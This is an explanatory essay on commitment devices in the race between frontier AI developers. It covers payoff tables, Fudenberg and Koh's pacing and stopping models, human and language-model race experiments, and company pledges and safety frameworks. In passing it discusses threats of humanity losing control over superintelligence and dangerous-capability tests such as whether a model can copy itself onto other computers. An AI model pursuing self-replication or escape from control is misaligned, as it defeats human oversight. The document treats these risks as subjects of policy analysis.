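# Commitment devices in the AI race: contracts, laws, monitoring and shared pauses

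## Why holding back is costly in a race, and what a commitment device changes

A commitment device is an arrangement that an actor makes in advance to change its own later payoffs or options, so that others can rely on what it will do. Examples include a contract with a penalty clause and a treaty with inspectors. Such devices matter for artificial intelligence because a handful of companies, and behind them the United States and China, are competing to build ever more capable systems. A company or state holds back when it declines to train, use or release a more capable system while its rivals could still do so. If it holds back alone, it may lose customers, staff, investment or military standing to rivals that continue. A commitment device changes these incentives by making racing less rewarding or restraint less dangerous.

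Most of the companies concerned are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest existing capability. In late 2026 the main American ones are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google; Meta; and SpaceX, which now runs Elon Musk's AI business. Nvidia designs the chips that most of them use. All six have signed an AI accord with the White House, and on 3 December they met the Trump administration's AI task force to set dates for internal controls and outside audits, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Alibaba is among the Chinese companies that aim to compete at the frontier. Independent evaluators of AI models, such as METR, check some of the developers' claims.

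### Why a developer takes a step it fears

Companies in most industries have reasons to be careful. Customers avoid products that hurt them, courts award damages, and regulators step in. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that these reasons are weaker in AI because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is, much of the harm falls on third parties, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay.

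Competition weakens them further. If coming first is worth more than coming second, a company can improve its expected place by cutting safety work to move faster. That worsens its rivals' expected places, so they cut safety work too. The companies end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but with riskier products. Drug makers also gain from reaching the market early, yet they have not cut safety in this way. Askell and colleagues find it most plausible that this is because liability, regulation and market pressure already make drug makers bear more of the cost of their failures.

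A developer can decide to build a dangerous system without being reckless or even optimistic. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives an example with states. Suppose the United States is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. It thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of the system, with human survival at stake. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, and it counts that outcome as equally bad, because it would leave the country either facing an uncontrolled system or at a rival's mercy. The government takes the danger of building seriously, but it builds because it thinks the bad outcome is more likely if it holds back. On these assumptions, anything that credibly brought the chance of China building below 10% would reverse the decision.

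### Temptation and exposure

The table below gives the payoffs for two developers who each choose once, without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row developer's payoff, and the second is its rival's. The units are arbitrary.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Developer races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both developers hold back, each gets 3, because progress is slower but they have time to make the systems safe. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, because neither gains a lead and both run the risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three risks that states face in such a race, which are being overtaken, war, and humanity's loss of control over AI.

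Racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does: 5 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and in July Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the term for the laboratories' position.

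Two separate motives produce the result. Temptation is the gain from racing against a rival that is holding back: 5 rather than 3. Exposure is the loss from stopping while the rival carries on: 0 rather than 1. They are worth keeping apart because they call for different remedies. A fine on whoever breaks an agreement works on temptation. It does nothing for a developer that would gladly stop and fears only that the other side won't. (Askell and colleagues draw a similar line when they list "low advantage" and "low exposure" among five conditions that favour cooperation between AI companies.)

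When people in the industry explain why they keep going, they nearly always describe the risk of slowing down alone. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, the company called the pause "a real competitive cost" and complained that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. Axios found the same fear among American laboratories and policymakers, who expect China to take the lead if the United States slows down alone.

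These statements deserve some skepticism, because a company can respectably admit that it fears being left behind, but none will announce that it hopes to overtake a more careful rival. The evidence for that temptation is more indirect. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, listed the profit motive among the obstacles to slowing down. It also noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, although OpenAI had postponed its own beyond 2026. A commitment device that dealt only with the fear of being left behind would not reduce the temptation to get ahead for profit.

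The table also treats restraint as all or nothing, but real restraint comes in degrees. Anthropic put off the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Such a delay gives up far less than the full drop from 3 to 0, so it is weak evidence of whether the company would skip a whole generation of models alone. Real rivals also meet more than once, which the table leaves out, and formal race models show that repetition can change the result.

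The payoffs can also change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that a careful company can start a "race to the top", because recruits and customers reward good practice and rivals then copy it. His evidence is mostly his own experience of hiring. He also concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. If he is right, reputation makes holding back more valuable, but it may not add enough to close a gap of 2, and Amodei now asks for legislation.

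### What a penalty changes, and when it stops working

We first assume that racing always carries an expected penalty of 2.5. Racing alone then yields 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 from holding back together. Racing against a racing rival yields 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, less than the 0 from holding back. Holding back is therefore best whatever the rival does, and neither developer needs to judge the other's intentions. But the penalty has to apply to both. If it applies to only one, that developer holds back and gets 0, while the other races and gets 5.

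Parties to an agreement often refuse terms this strict because they don't want to be fined for responding to a cheat. Suppose instead that the penalty lapses if the rival defects, by continuing to race after agreeing to hold back. Against a rival that keeps its word, racing still yields only 2.5, while holding back yields 3. If the rival races, the payoffs return to 1 for racing and 0 for holding back. There are now two stable outcomes, both sides holding back or both racing, in which neither side can do better by changing course alone. Neither side gains by racing while the other holds back, but a side that holds back still risks getting 0 if the other races.

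In this second game, each side needs assurance that the other will hold back, and the table shows how much. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2.5p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 1.5p. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if p is more than two thirds. Raising the penalty for lone racing to 4 lowers that threshold to one third. A heavier penalty reduces the trust required, but never to zero as long as the penalty lapses.

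Game theorists call this second structure a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman claim that a race to superintelligence is already one, even without a penalty. They think the dangers of war, loss of control and concentrated power at home are so great that each state would rather see nobody build superintelligence than build it first. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. They therefore think that verification (checking by others that a party is doing what it agreed to do) could be far from perfect and still suffice.

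The conclusion depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at five times a solo win, a ratio that a government will not accept if it expects to keep control of its own system. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) derives either a forced race or a trust dilemma from one model, depending largely on how bad states believe a loss of control would be.

With two stable outcomes, a mistaken belief about the rival is enough to produce the bad one, which worries Rendall and colleagues. They quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" as a sign of how firmly the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States, and argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues report a different reading of China from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which pointed to a roadmap towards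 superintelligence from Alibaba's chief executive, with over $53 billion in investments. That is one company's plan, and it is weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do if the United States offered to stop.

### How large a penalty has to be

The figure of 2.5 was an expected penalty, which bundles together the size of the sanction and the chance of getting caught. Separating them gives the standard condition for deterrence:

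probability of detection × penalty ≥ gain from defecting

In the table, the gain from defecting on a rival that holds back is 2. A penalty of 5 with a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter defection, because the expected penalty is 2.5. If the chance of detection falls to 10%, the penalty must be at least 20, which is four times the value of winning.

The size of these penalties is limited because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Binding states is even harder. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment between states could outweigh the stakes when a government believes its survival is in question. Once a penalty has reached its limit, the parties can strengthen the commitment only by raising the chance of detection or reducing the gain from breaking it.

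The detection lag, the time between a breach and its discovery by the other parties, affects both the gain from cheating and the penalty. A defector gets its payoff of 5 only while the rival is still holding back. If the rival finds out within days and resumes, the defector's payoff soon drops to 1, and it may gain little overall. If the rival finds out after a year, it may be unable to catch up, and the penalty may be impossible to collect. Monitoring can therefore help even where nobody can impose a fine, because it shortens the time in which a defector benefits from cheating.

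Punishment also takes resources. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2019), in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, distinguish penalties that rivals impose on each other, such as refusing to share knowledge with a team that ignores safety rules, from penalties that an institution imposes. A rival that punishes must use its own resources. An institution is expensive to maintain but can narrow the options of everyone under it. In both cases, they write, sanctions sustain cooperation only if they "fit the crime", growing with the severity of the breach. That finding comes from general models and laboratory experiments on cooperation, so applying it to AI developers is an extrapolation.

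### Giving up options on purpose

A developer may have good reason to expose itself to a penalty. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic explanation that limiting one's own options can be an advantage, because it changes what others expect and therefore what they do. One of his examples is the corporation's legal "right" to be sued. No company wants a lawsuit, but a company that no one could sue would struggle to make a promise that anyone would accept. Similarly, a developer that keeps every option open has no way to convince its rivals that it will stay stopped.

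Self-binding does not always help, though, as the table shows. Suppose one developer irrevocably stops. Under the original payoffs, its rival gets 3 by stopping too and 5 by continuing, so it continues. Under the lapsing penalty, continuing yields only 2.5, so the rival stops as well. An unconditional promise to stop therefore works only if the rival already has no incentive to exploit it.

A conditional promise works better. If a developer can bind itself to hold back for exactly as long as its rival does, then even under the original payoffs the rival gets 3 by holding back and 1 by racing, so it will hold back. This works only if the rival believes the promise and the first developer can detect a breach quickly enough to react. Katzke and Futerman describe this kind of conditional device, and they class a bare public statement as a weak device because a developer that breaks it loses little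 beyond credibility.

OpenAI's September pause had no such condition, and it gave rivals no new reason to stop. Amodei (2026) makes a similar distinction in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his first essay on pacing, from the same month. He commits Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators unilaterally, but leaves limits on the speed of progress to agreements with other companies and governments.

### Six questions to ask of any device

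These questions apply to promises, contracts, statutes and treaties alike. A poor answer to any of them points to a way the device fails to bind.

- What does it limit? A ban on releasing a model leaves its developer free to use it in-house to build the next one. Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait after training, which La Nación describes, covers that internal use.
- Who can see a breach, and how soon? The answer supplies the probability in the deterrence condition, and the detection lag.
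- Who decides that a breach has occurred, or that the moment to stop has come? OpenAI, which proposes shared safety standards tied to capability thresholds, accepts that interpreting them "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". It matters a good deal whether the judge is the company under the rule.
- What is the penalty? Apart from its size, the points to check are whether the offender can pay it, whether anyone has a reason to impose it, and whether it lapses when someone else defects.
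- Who is outside? Any rival that the device does not cover can still race for 5 while everyone inside sits at 0.
- Who can change the rule? A developer that can rewrite its own promise next month has kept the option it claims to have given up, and its rivals will plan accordingly.

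## When rivals can hold back without an outside enforcer

In the two-developer table, neither side can respond to a breach. A real company that has slowed down can speed up again if a rival takes advantage, and that threat might keep both slow without fines or inspectors.

Company leaders doubt that they could coordinate a pause. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but called it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange and ask what makes coordination hard. In September they followed it with a second model, in which firms can slow down as well as stop.

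Formal models of AI races go back to *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in which developers decide once how much safety to give up for speed. They cannot watch each other and respond, which is the focus of both newer models.

### A race against a moving safety line

The September model is the closer fit to pacing, which means slowing capability growth to a rate that safety work can match. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, describe two firms that each choose a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a full pause) to 1 (racing flat out). The firms care only about profit. The other ingredients are:

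- A₁ and A₂, the two firms' capabilities. Each rises at the speed its owner chooses and never falls. The higher of the two is the frontier.
- X, the safety line, which is the capability level that alignment research and institutions can cope with. It rises at a constant rate g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
- D, the distance by which the frontier exceeds the safety line.
- λ, the risk of disaster per unit of time. It is zero while the frontier stays on or below the safety line. Above the line it is positive and never falls as D grows. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good, whichever firm caused it.
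- α and β, which set profits. Firm 1 earns e^(αA₁ − βA₂) at each moment, so its profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance together.
- r, the rate at which the firms discount future profits.

A pacing firm moves along the safety line at speed g and runs no risk. A racing firm moves at speed 1, so the frontier pulls away from the line.

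Two comparisons settle what the firms do. If both race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1−g)(α−β), because each firm's gain from its own progress partly cancels against the harm from its rival's. If one firm speeds up while its rival's path stays the same, nothing cancels, and its profit grows faster by (1−g)α. These two numbers turn out to be the cutoffs for the risk λ. (When risk varies with D, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard" in its place, which is the constant risk that would make racing from the safety line worth the same.)

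- Below (1−g)(α−β), racing is stable and permanent pacing is not.
- Between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1−g)α, pacing is stable and endless racing by both firms is not.

In the lowest region, the firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so they have no coordination problem and would turn down an agreement to slow down even if someone offered to enforce it for free. The public might still want such an agreement, since the firms count only their own lost profits. If the firms also counted some of the losses to society, pacing would become easier to sustain.

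The middle region has a width of (1−g)β, so it exists only because firms hurt each other by advancing. A larger β means fiercer rivalry, which lowers the first cutoff and leaves the second unchanged, so joint restraint becomes possible at lower levels of risk. This happens because firms gain little when both race if each one's progress mostly takes business from the other.

Faster safety work lowers both cutoffs. With α = 2, β = 1 and a constant risk above the line, raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4 (arithmetic). At a risk of 0.45, only racing is stable before this change, but endless racing is no longer stable after it. When risk grows in proportion to D, however, Fudenberg and Koh find that a racing equilibrium can persist even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

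### Why slowing down alone fails

One of the paper's examples uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2. With these values and a constant risk of 0.75 above the safety line, the firms are in the middle region. The following payoffs, per unit of a firm's starting profit, are calculated from the paper's formulas for two firms that start level on the line. If both pace forever, each gets 0.400. If both race forever, each gets 0.364. If one paces and the other races, the pacing firm gets 0.267 and the racing firm gets 0.444.

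The order is the same as in the two-developer table. The firm that paces alone does worst because it gives up profit without gaining any safety, since risk depends on the frontier, which its rival now sets.

A shorter slowdown doesn't help either. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which a firm with a small lead moves along the safety line until its rival catches up, and then both race. Risk in this case rises with D, with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately, because it gives up its lead for a brief safe interval. The difference is only about 1.5%, but a profit-maximising firm will still race.

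The same slowdown is worthwhile if the rival also slows down. In the paper's pacing equilibrium, the firm behind races until it catches up while the leader waits on the safety line, and then both pace. Neither firm gains by departing from this plan as long as the risk is above the lower cutoff.

In a second arrangement, both firms pace under the threat that if either ever speeds up, both will race forever. In the example, a firm that breaks away gets 0.364 if its rival responds instantly, which is less than the 0.400 it had. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a racing rival throughout the middle region. The punishing firm therefore sacrifices nothing by racing, whereas it might have to sacrifice something to impose a fine or a boycott.

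Racing forever is a drastic punishment, though, and two firms that had fallen into it might both gain from starting again. A firm might therefore cheat, expecting to be forgiven. The first arrangement looks less vulnerable to this, since a firm that has got ahead can put things right by waiting.

A larger difficulty is that mutual racing is also stable in the middle region, so the firms there face another trust dilemma. A public agreement could shift their expectations from racing to pacing, even with no penalty for breaking it.

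If the frontier is already well above the safety line, firms can lose more than they gain by waiting for safety work to catch up. In the example, two equally capable firms prefer waiting to racing only if the overshoot is less than about 0.04 units of capability, a gap that safety work closes in under a tenth of a time unit (arithmetic). Evidence that capabilities have already outrun safety would therefore make firms less likely to slow down on their own, even though that is when a slowdown is most needed.

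### How long a breach can stay hidden

All of this assumes that each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, developers have new models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag L between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability earns nothing, creates no risk and is invisible to the rival.

Suppose one firm secretly starts racing. Its rival finds out after a time L, by which point the cheat has a lead of (1−g)L, so slower detection means a larger lead. The rival then races too, but both firms are now moving at top speed, so the lead never closes.

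In the paper, B(L) is the value of cheating and P(0) is the value of pacing, and pacing survives only if B(L) is no larger than P(0). With a constant risk of 0.75, B(L) = 0.4444 − 0.0808e^(−2.25L). At L = 0 this is 0.364, the value of both firms racing. As L grows, it rises towards 0.444, the value of racing beside a rival that never finds out. Pacing is worth 0.400, so cheating and pacing are equally valuable when e^(−2.25L) = 0.55, or L ≈ 0.27. The table shows the same calculation for two other levels of risk.

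| Risk above the safety line | Both race | One races and is never found out | Both pace | Longest lag that sustains pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.385 | 0.476 | 0.400 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.364 | 0.444 | 0.400 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.345 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.61 |

Raising the risk by half, from 0.60 to 0.90, makes the tolerable lag about seven times longer. Below a risk of 0.5, the firms prefer to race even when they can see everything, so no lag is short enough. At a risk of 1 or more, pacing is sustainable with any lag.

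The lags are in the model's own units of time, not months. A lag of 0.27 units is about nine months if a racing firm would double its profit every year beside a rival that stood still, but about eight years if the unit is based on a discount rate of 10% a year. The example isn't meant to match both the profit growth and the discount rate of a real industry, so I would take only the direction and the steepness from it.

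The result supports using embedded evaluators, independent assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. Fudenberg and Koh also draw this conclusion and name METR as a possible example. If an evaluator reports on internal systems, rivals no longer have to wait for a release to discover a breach. A firm may want to admit an evaluator out of self-interest, because its own openness allows its rival to slow down.

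In the model, only deployed systems are dangerous, which is a simplification. If in-house systems are dangerous too, a cheater would face some risk before earning anything, which makes cheating less attractive. But its rival would also face that risk, without knowing about it.

### When a stop cannot be undone

*Racing to Ruin*, the July paper, uses a harsher model. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops, and a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes from advancing the frontier, so it ends once both firms have stopped. After that, both still earn money from what they have already built.

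Rivals can hold back fairly well without an outside enforcer if they can observe each other perfectly. Fudenberg and Koh identify a ceiling, the point at which a firm would rather stop than continue even if its rival's technology were frozen. Neither firm goes past it. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see that it has stopped and will then have no reason to go on alone. Competition can still carry both firms further than a monopolist would go.

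Firms may keep racing if they are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. In the model, a firm learns of its rival's stop after a random delay that averages 1/ω. A firm that stops first falls behind during the delay and still faces the risk that its rival creates. In the paper's example, α = 0.5, β = 0.25, r = 0.1 and λ = 1, so the critical value of ω is rα/(λ−α+β) = 1/15. If the average delay exceeds 15 time units, endless racing can be an equilibrium, and it makes disaster certain. Equilibria in which both firms stop also exist.

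The tolerance is as long as 15 units, even though the expected wait for a disaster is one unit, because a safe joint stop is worth much more than an endless race. In this example the stop is worth 10 and the race about 1.2 (arithmetic), so even a small chance that the rival notices in time justifies stopping. Katzke and Futerman's one-in-nine threshold rests on the same kind of assumption. Firms that see less difference between the two outcomes need their rivals to notice much sooner.

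Faster detection creates a different problem. Each firm now wants to stop, but wants the other to stop first, because the last to stop ends up slightly ahead. Economists call this a war of attrition. The advantage of stopping last is roughly proportional to the average detection delay, while both firms lose a fixed share of value for every moment they both wait. When detection is fast enough, the firms therefore still overshoot the ceiling, but halving the delay roughly halves the bound on the expected overshoot.

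Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that each firm knows its rival to be rational, and suppose that some rivals will never stop, whatever they see. If firms think a rival is too unlikely to be rational, they race to disaster in every equilibrium. When trust is intermediate, rational firms may stop together at once or may race forever. When trust is high, stopping first becomes attractive, and the chance that two rational firms race forever falls with the square of the odds that a rival is rational.

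Without an outside enforcer, better monitoring can backfire. It makes stopping first safer, because a rational rival responds sooner. But it also reduces what a firm loses by racing until its rival has demonstrably stopped, and if both firms wait for that, neither stops. In the paper's example, the odds that a rival is rational are 0.09 (about an 8% chance), and firms can agree to stop together if the average monitoring delay is longer than about 2.3 time units. With delays between 2.3 and 0.56 units, neither firm stops in any equilibrium. Below 0.56, stopping becomes possible again.

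With these numbers, this result arises only if each firm thinks the chance that its rival is rational is between about 7% and 12% (calculated from the paper's formulas). I would treat it as a warning about half-measures, not as an argument against monitoring. Shorter lags never hurt in the September model, but in that model both firms are known to be rational.

Which model fits depends on whether the restraint can be reversed. OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's six-week delay were both reversible, so they are closer to the September model. Dismantling a data centre would be closer to the July model. The July paper warns that if firms can restart, the ceiling no longer holds, and threats to resume can support an early stop or prolong a race.

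Rivals' willingness to hold back also depends on whether the danger ends when development does. If a powerful system remains dangerous after both firms stop, stopping removes only the additional risk from going further. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in this case, a high but constant background risk does not stop the race, and that raising it uniformly can make firms race for longer because they have less of a future to protect.

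### What people do in an experimental race

Both models assume that firms calculate correctly and expect their rivals to do the same. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race with simple rules. They recruited 471 participants through the online research platform Prolific, of whom 340 completed the experiment. The main regressions cover 338 people in 172 pairs.

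Each participant played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately: 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players split it.

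Only a winner or a tied player risked a setback from playing Unsafe, and a setback meant losing everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The three groups differed only in this maximum.

The temptation to choose Unsafe was strong. In a nine-round race, the average length under these rules, two players who always choose Safe get 59 each. Two who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 each when the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Yet even at 90%, a player who chooses Unsafe just once against an always-Safe rival gains a tiny lead that wins the whole prize, with a 10% risk of a setback, for an expected payoff of about 99.

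The results did not support the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Unsafe play was almost the same at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%, with a standardised difference of −0.03 (Cohen's d, the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread). Participants' attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing this behaviour. Unsafe play was higher there than in the other two groups, with differences of 0.34 and 0.32. Those are small to moderate effects, and each only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction. (One caption in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the signs of its own test statistics and the regressions contradict it.)

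The rival's previous move was the best predictor of behaviour in the main regressions. If the rival had just played Unsafe, the odds that a participant would do the same were about 2.4 times as high in one of the simpler regressions. In the fullest regression, they were about 1.8 times as high for a participant whose own last move had been Safe. This fits the idea that people match a rival who races, as the threat in the September model requires. But these results are from an exploratory analysis. In the preregistered type of regression, which allows for differences between pairs, the corresponding odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the effect narrowly misses statistical significance.

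The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. Falling behind is associated with more Unsafe play, but the association is significant in only one of the two full regressions (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). It also applies only when both players had just chosen Safe. When a participant had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates go in the opposite direction. I don't think this experiment establishes that falling behind drives unsafe development, although it remains a reasonable hypothesis.

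The design also differs from the situation Fudenberg and Koh describe. Each player's setback was private, so one player's recklessness could not destroy the other's earnings. Mutual Unsafe play also paid more per round than mutual Safe play. The experiment therefore tests how people trade speed against their own risk when they have a rival, and provides much less evidence on whether a shared danger would lead them to slow down together.

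### Language models in the same race

In August, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with language models as the players. The team includes both people who wrote the human study, so this extends their work and is not an independent check. They compared 60 sequences of play from each of seven models with 340 from humans.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but most of its sequences fitted none of the eleven common patterns of play that the researchers identified. People showed all eleven patterns, whereas 95% of GPT-5-nano's sequences fell into three.

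The models also differed in what best predicted their choices. For Claude Sonnet 5, as for humans, it was the rival's previous move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the level of risk. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the prompt gave its company's executive a high appetite for risk, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50%) than when leading (63%).

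It isn't clear that the models playing the game understand it. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on a different, much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. The seven main models may well do better. Still, a sensible-looking series of moves is weak evidence of strategic reasoning, and these results don't show how a company's executives would behave.

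The comparison with theory is also discouraging. Fernández Domingos and Han had built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. In Pham and colleagues' reconstruction of it, Unsafe play should fall from 98% at a maximum risk of 60% to about 2% at 90% when payoffs strongly influence which strategies spread. The human participants barely changed. The model fits the human data better only when payoffs have very little influence, and then it explains much less.

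### From two players to an industry

Models like these are good for testing whether an argument is logically sound. In the September paper, two selfish firms can sustain a slowdown on their own if the danger to their profits is large enough and they can see each other's progress. This is a counterexample to the common claim that competition makes any slowdown impossible without government. The paper also shows that a shared wish to slow down may not be enough, because racing remains stable over a wide range of cases in which both firms would prefer to pace.

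It is unclear which case the industry is in. Nobody has measured λ for a frontier developer, and estimating β would require knowing how much profit one laboratory's progress takes from another. People also disagree about where the safety line is. Without these numbers, people can assume a high or low risk depending on whether they already believe in pacing.

The July paper's argument about perfect observation extends to more than two firms, because each time one stops, the rest face the same choice. But it holds only if every firm can observe the others and behaves rationally. A single developer that ignores the danger could keep advancing the frontier for all of them.

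In the September model, safety work also advances at a fixed speed, whatever the firms do. A real developer could move researchers from capabilities to safety during a slowdown, which would raise g and make pacing easier. But if safety researchers need the newest systems to make progress, slowing the frontier would lower g.

The experiments, by contrast, show real choices, but by individuals playing for small sums over a few minutes, with no board, investors, regulators or reputation to consider. I would use the finding about matching a rival's last move to decide what to look for in the record of actual companies, but not to predict how often they will cut corners.

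I think the most serious omission is disagreement about the danger. Both papers assume that the firms know the risk and know that their rival knows it. Suppose instead that one firm in the earlier example puts the risk at 0.75 and its rival puts it at 0.4. The first firm would pace if its rival did, but the rival would race even with a perfect view of the first firm's systems, because at 0.4 it expects to earn more by racing.

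## Promises a company makes on its own

A developer can announce limits on its own conduct even if it disagrees with its rivals about the danger, and most of the leading developers have published promises of some kind. A promise binds only if the company would lose more than it gained by breaking it. In the two-developer table, a developer whose rival holds back gains 2 by racing instead of holding back too, so the penalty for breaking a promise would have to be more than 2. A few statutes now make a developer's published safety policy enforceable. Otherwise, the penalty has to come from the company's employees, customers or owners.

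### Who could hold a company to its word

Employees probably have the most power to hold a company to its promises. Few people can build frontier models, rival companies are eager to hire them, and they learn of a breach before outsiders do. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but questions whether the recruits' stated reasons are reliable. Applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not those practices decided their choice, so other companies may get a false impression.

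Employees can also resign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). But one resignation does little harm to a large company, and an employee who leaves can no longer object from inside.

Customers and investors have less information to judge a company by. Amodei says that customers sometimes reward good practice, as recruits do, but a customer cannot see whether a developer has kept to a limit on its internal training. Investors normally count a delay as lost revenue, unless they expect an accident to cost more.

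Corporate structure can help a little. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. This protects directors who choose to give up profit, but it doesn't oblige them to pause. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over how the directors strike that balance, so a rival that relied on the company's promise can't.

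All these pressures depend on someone noticing that the company has broken its promise, and the company can avoid a breach by rewriting the promise first.

### What the companies have promised

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

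OpenAI's promise to drop out and help a value-aligned rival is meant for the end of a race, when a leader might skip safety work because a competitor is close behind. If the leader knew that its nearest competitor would do this, it could take its time. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is value-aligned and how close it has come. Competitors tend to doubt each other's caution, so a leader would be unwise to slow down expecting OpenAI to drop out.

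Safety frameworks are more specific policies, published by developers, that state which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and other leading companies followed. A developer tests whether a model can, for example, copy itself onto other computers or help a novice make a biological weapon. If the results are bad enough, the developer promises not to release the model until it has adequate safeguards. Anthropic went further and committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to make them safe. The policy states what would start a pause and what would end it, but the company itself runs most of the tests and interprets the results.

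Several frameworks also let the company relax its commitments if competitors don't match them. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Anthropic's October 2024 revision of its framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to a risk that already existed.

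These clauses work like the lapsing penalty in the two-developer game. They keep a careful company from being left with 0 while a rival races, but for the same reason they leave mutual racing stable. They also tie the standard to the least careful developer near the frontier. If one company releases a dangerous system without safeguards, all the others could have grounds to relax theirs, and each would decide for itself what counts as comparable.

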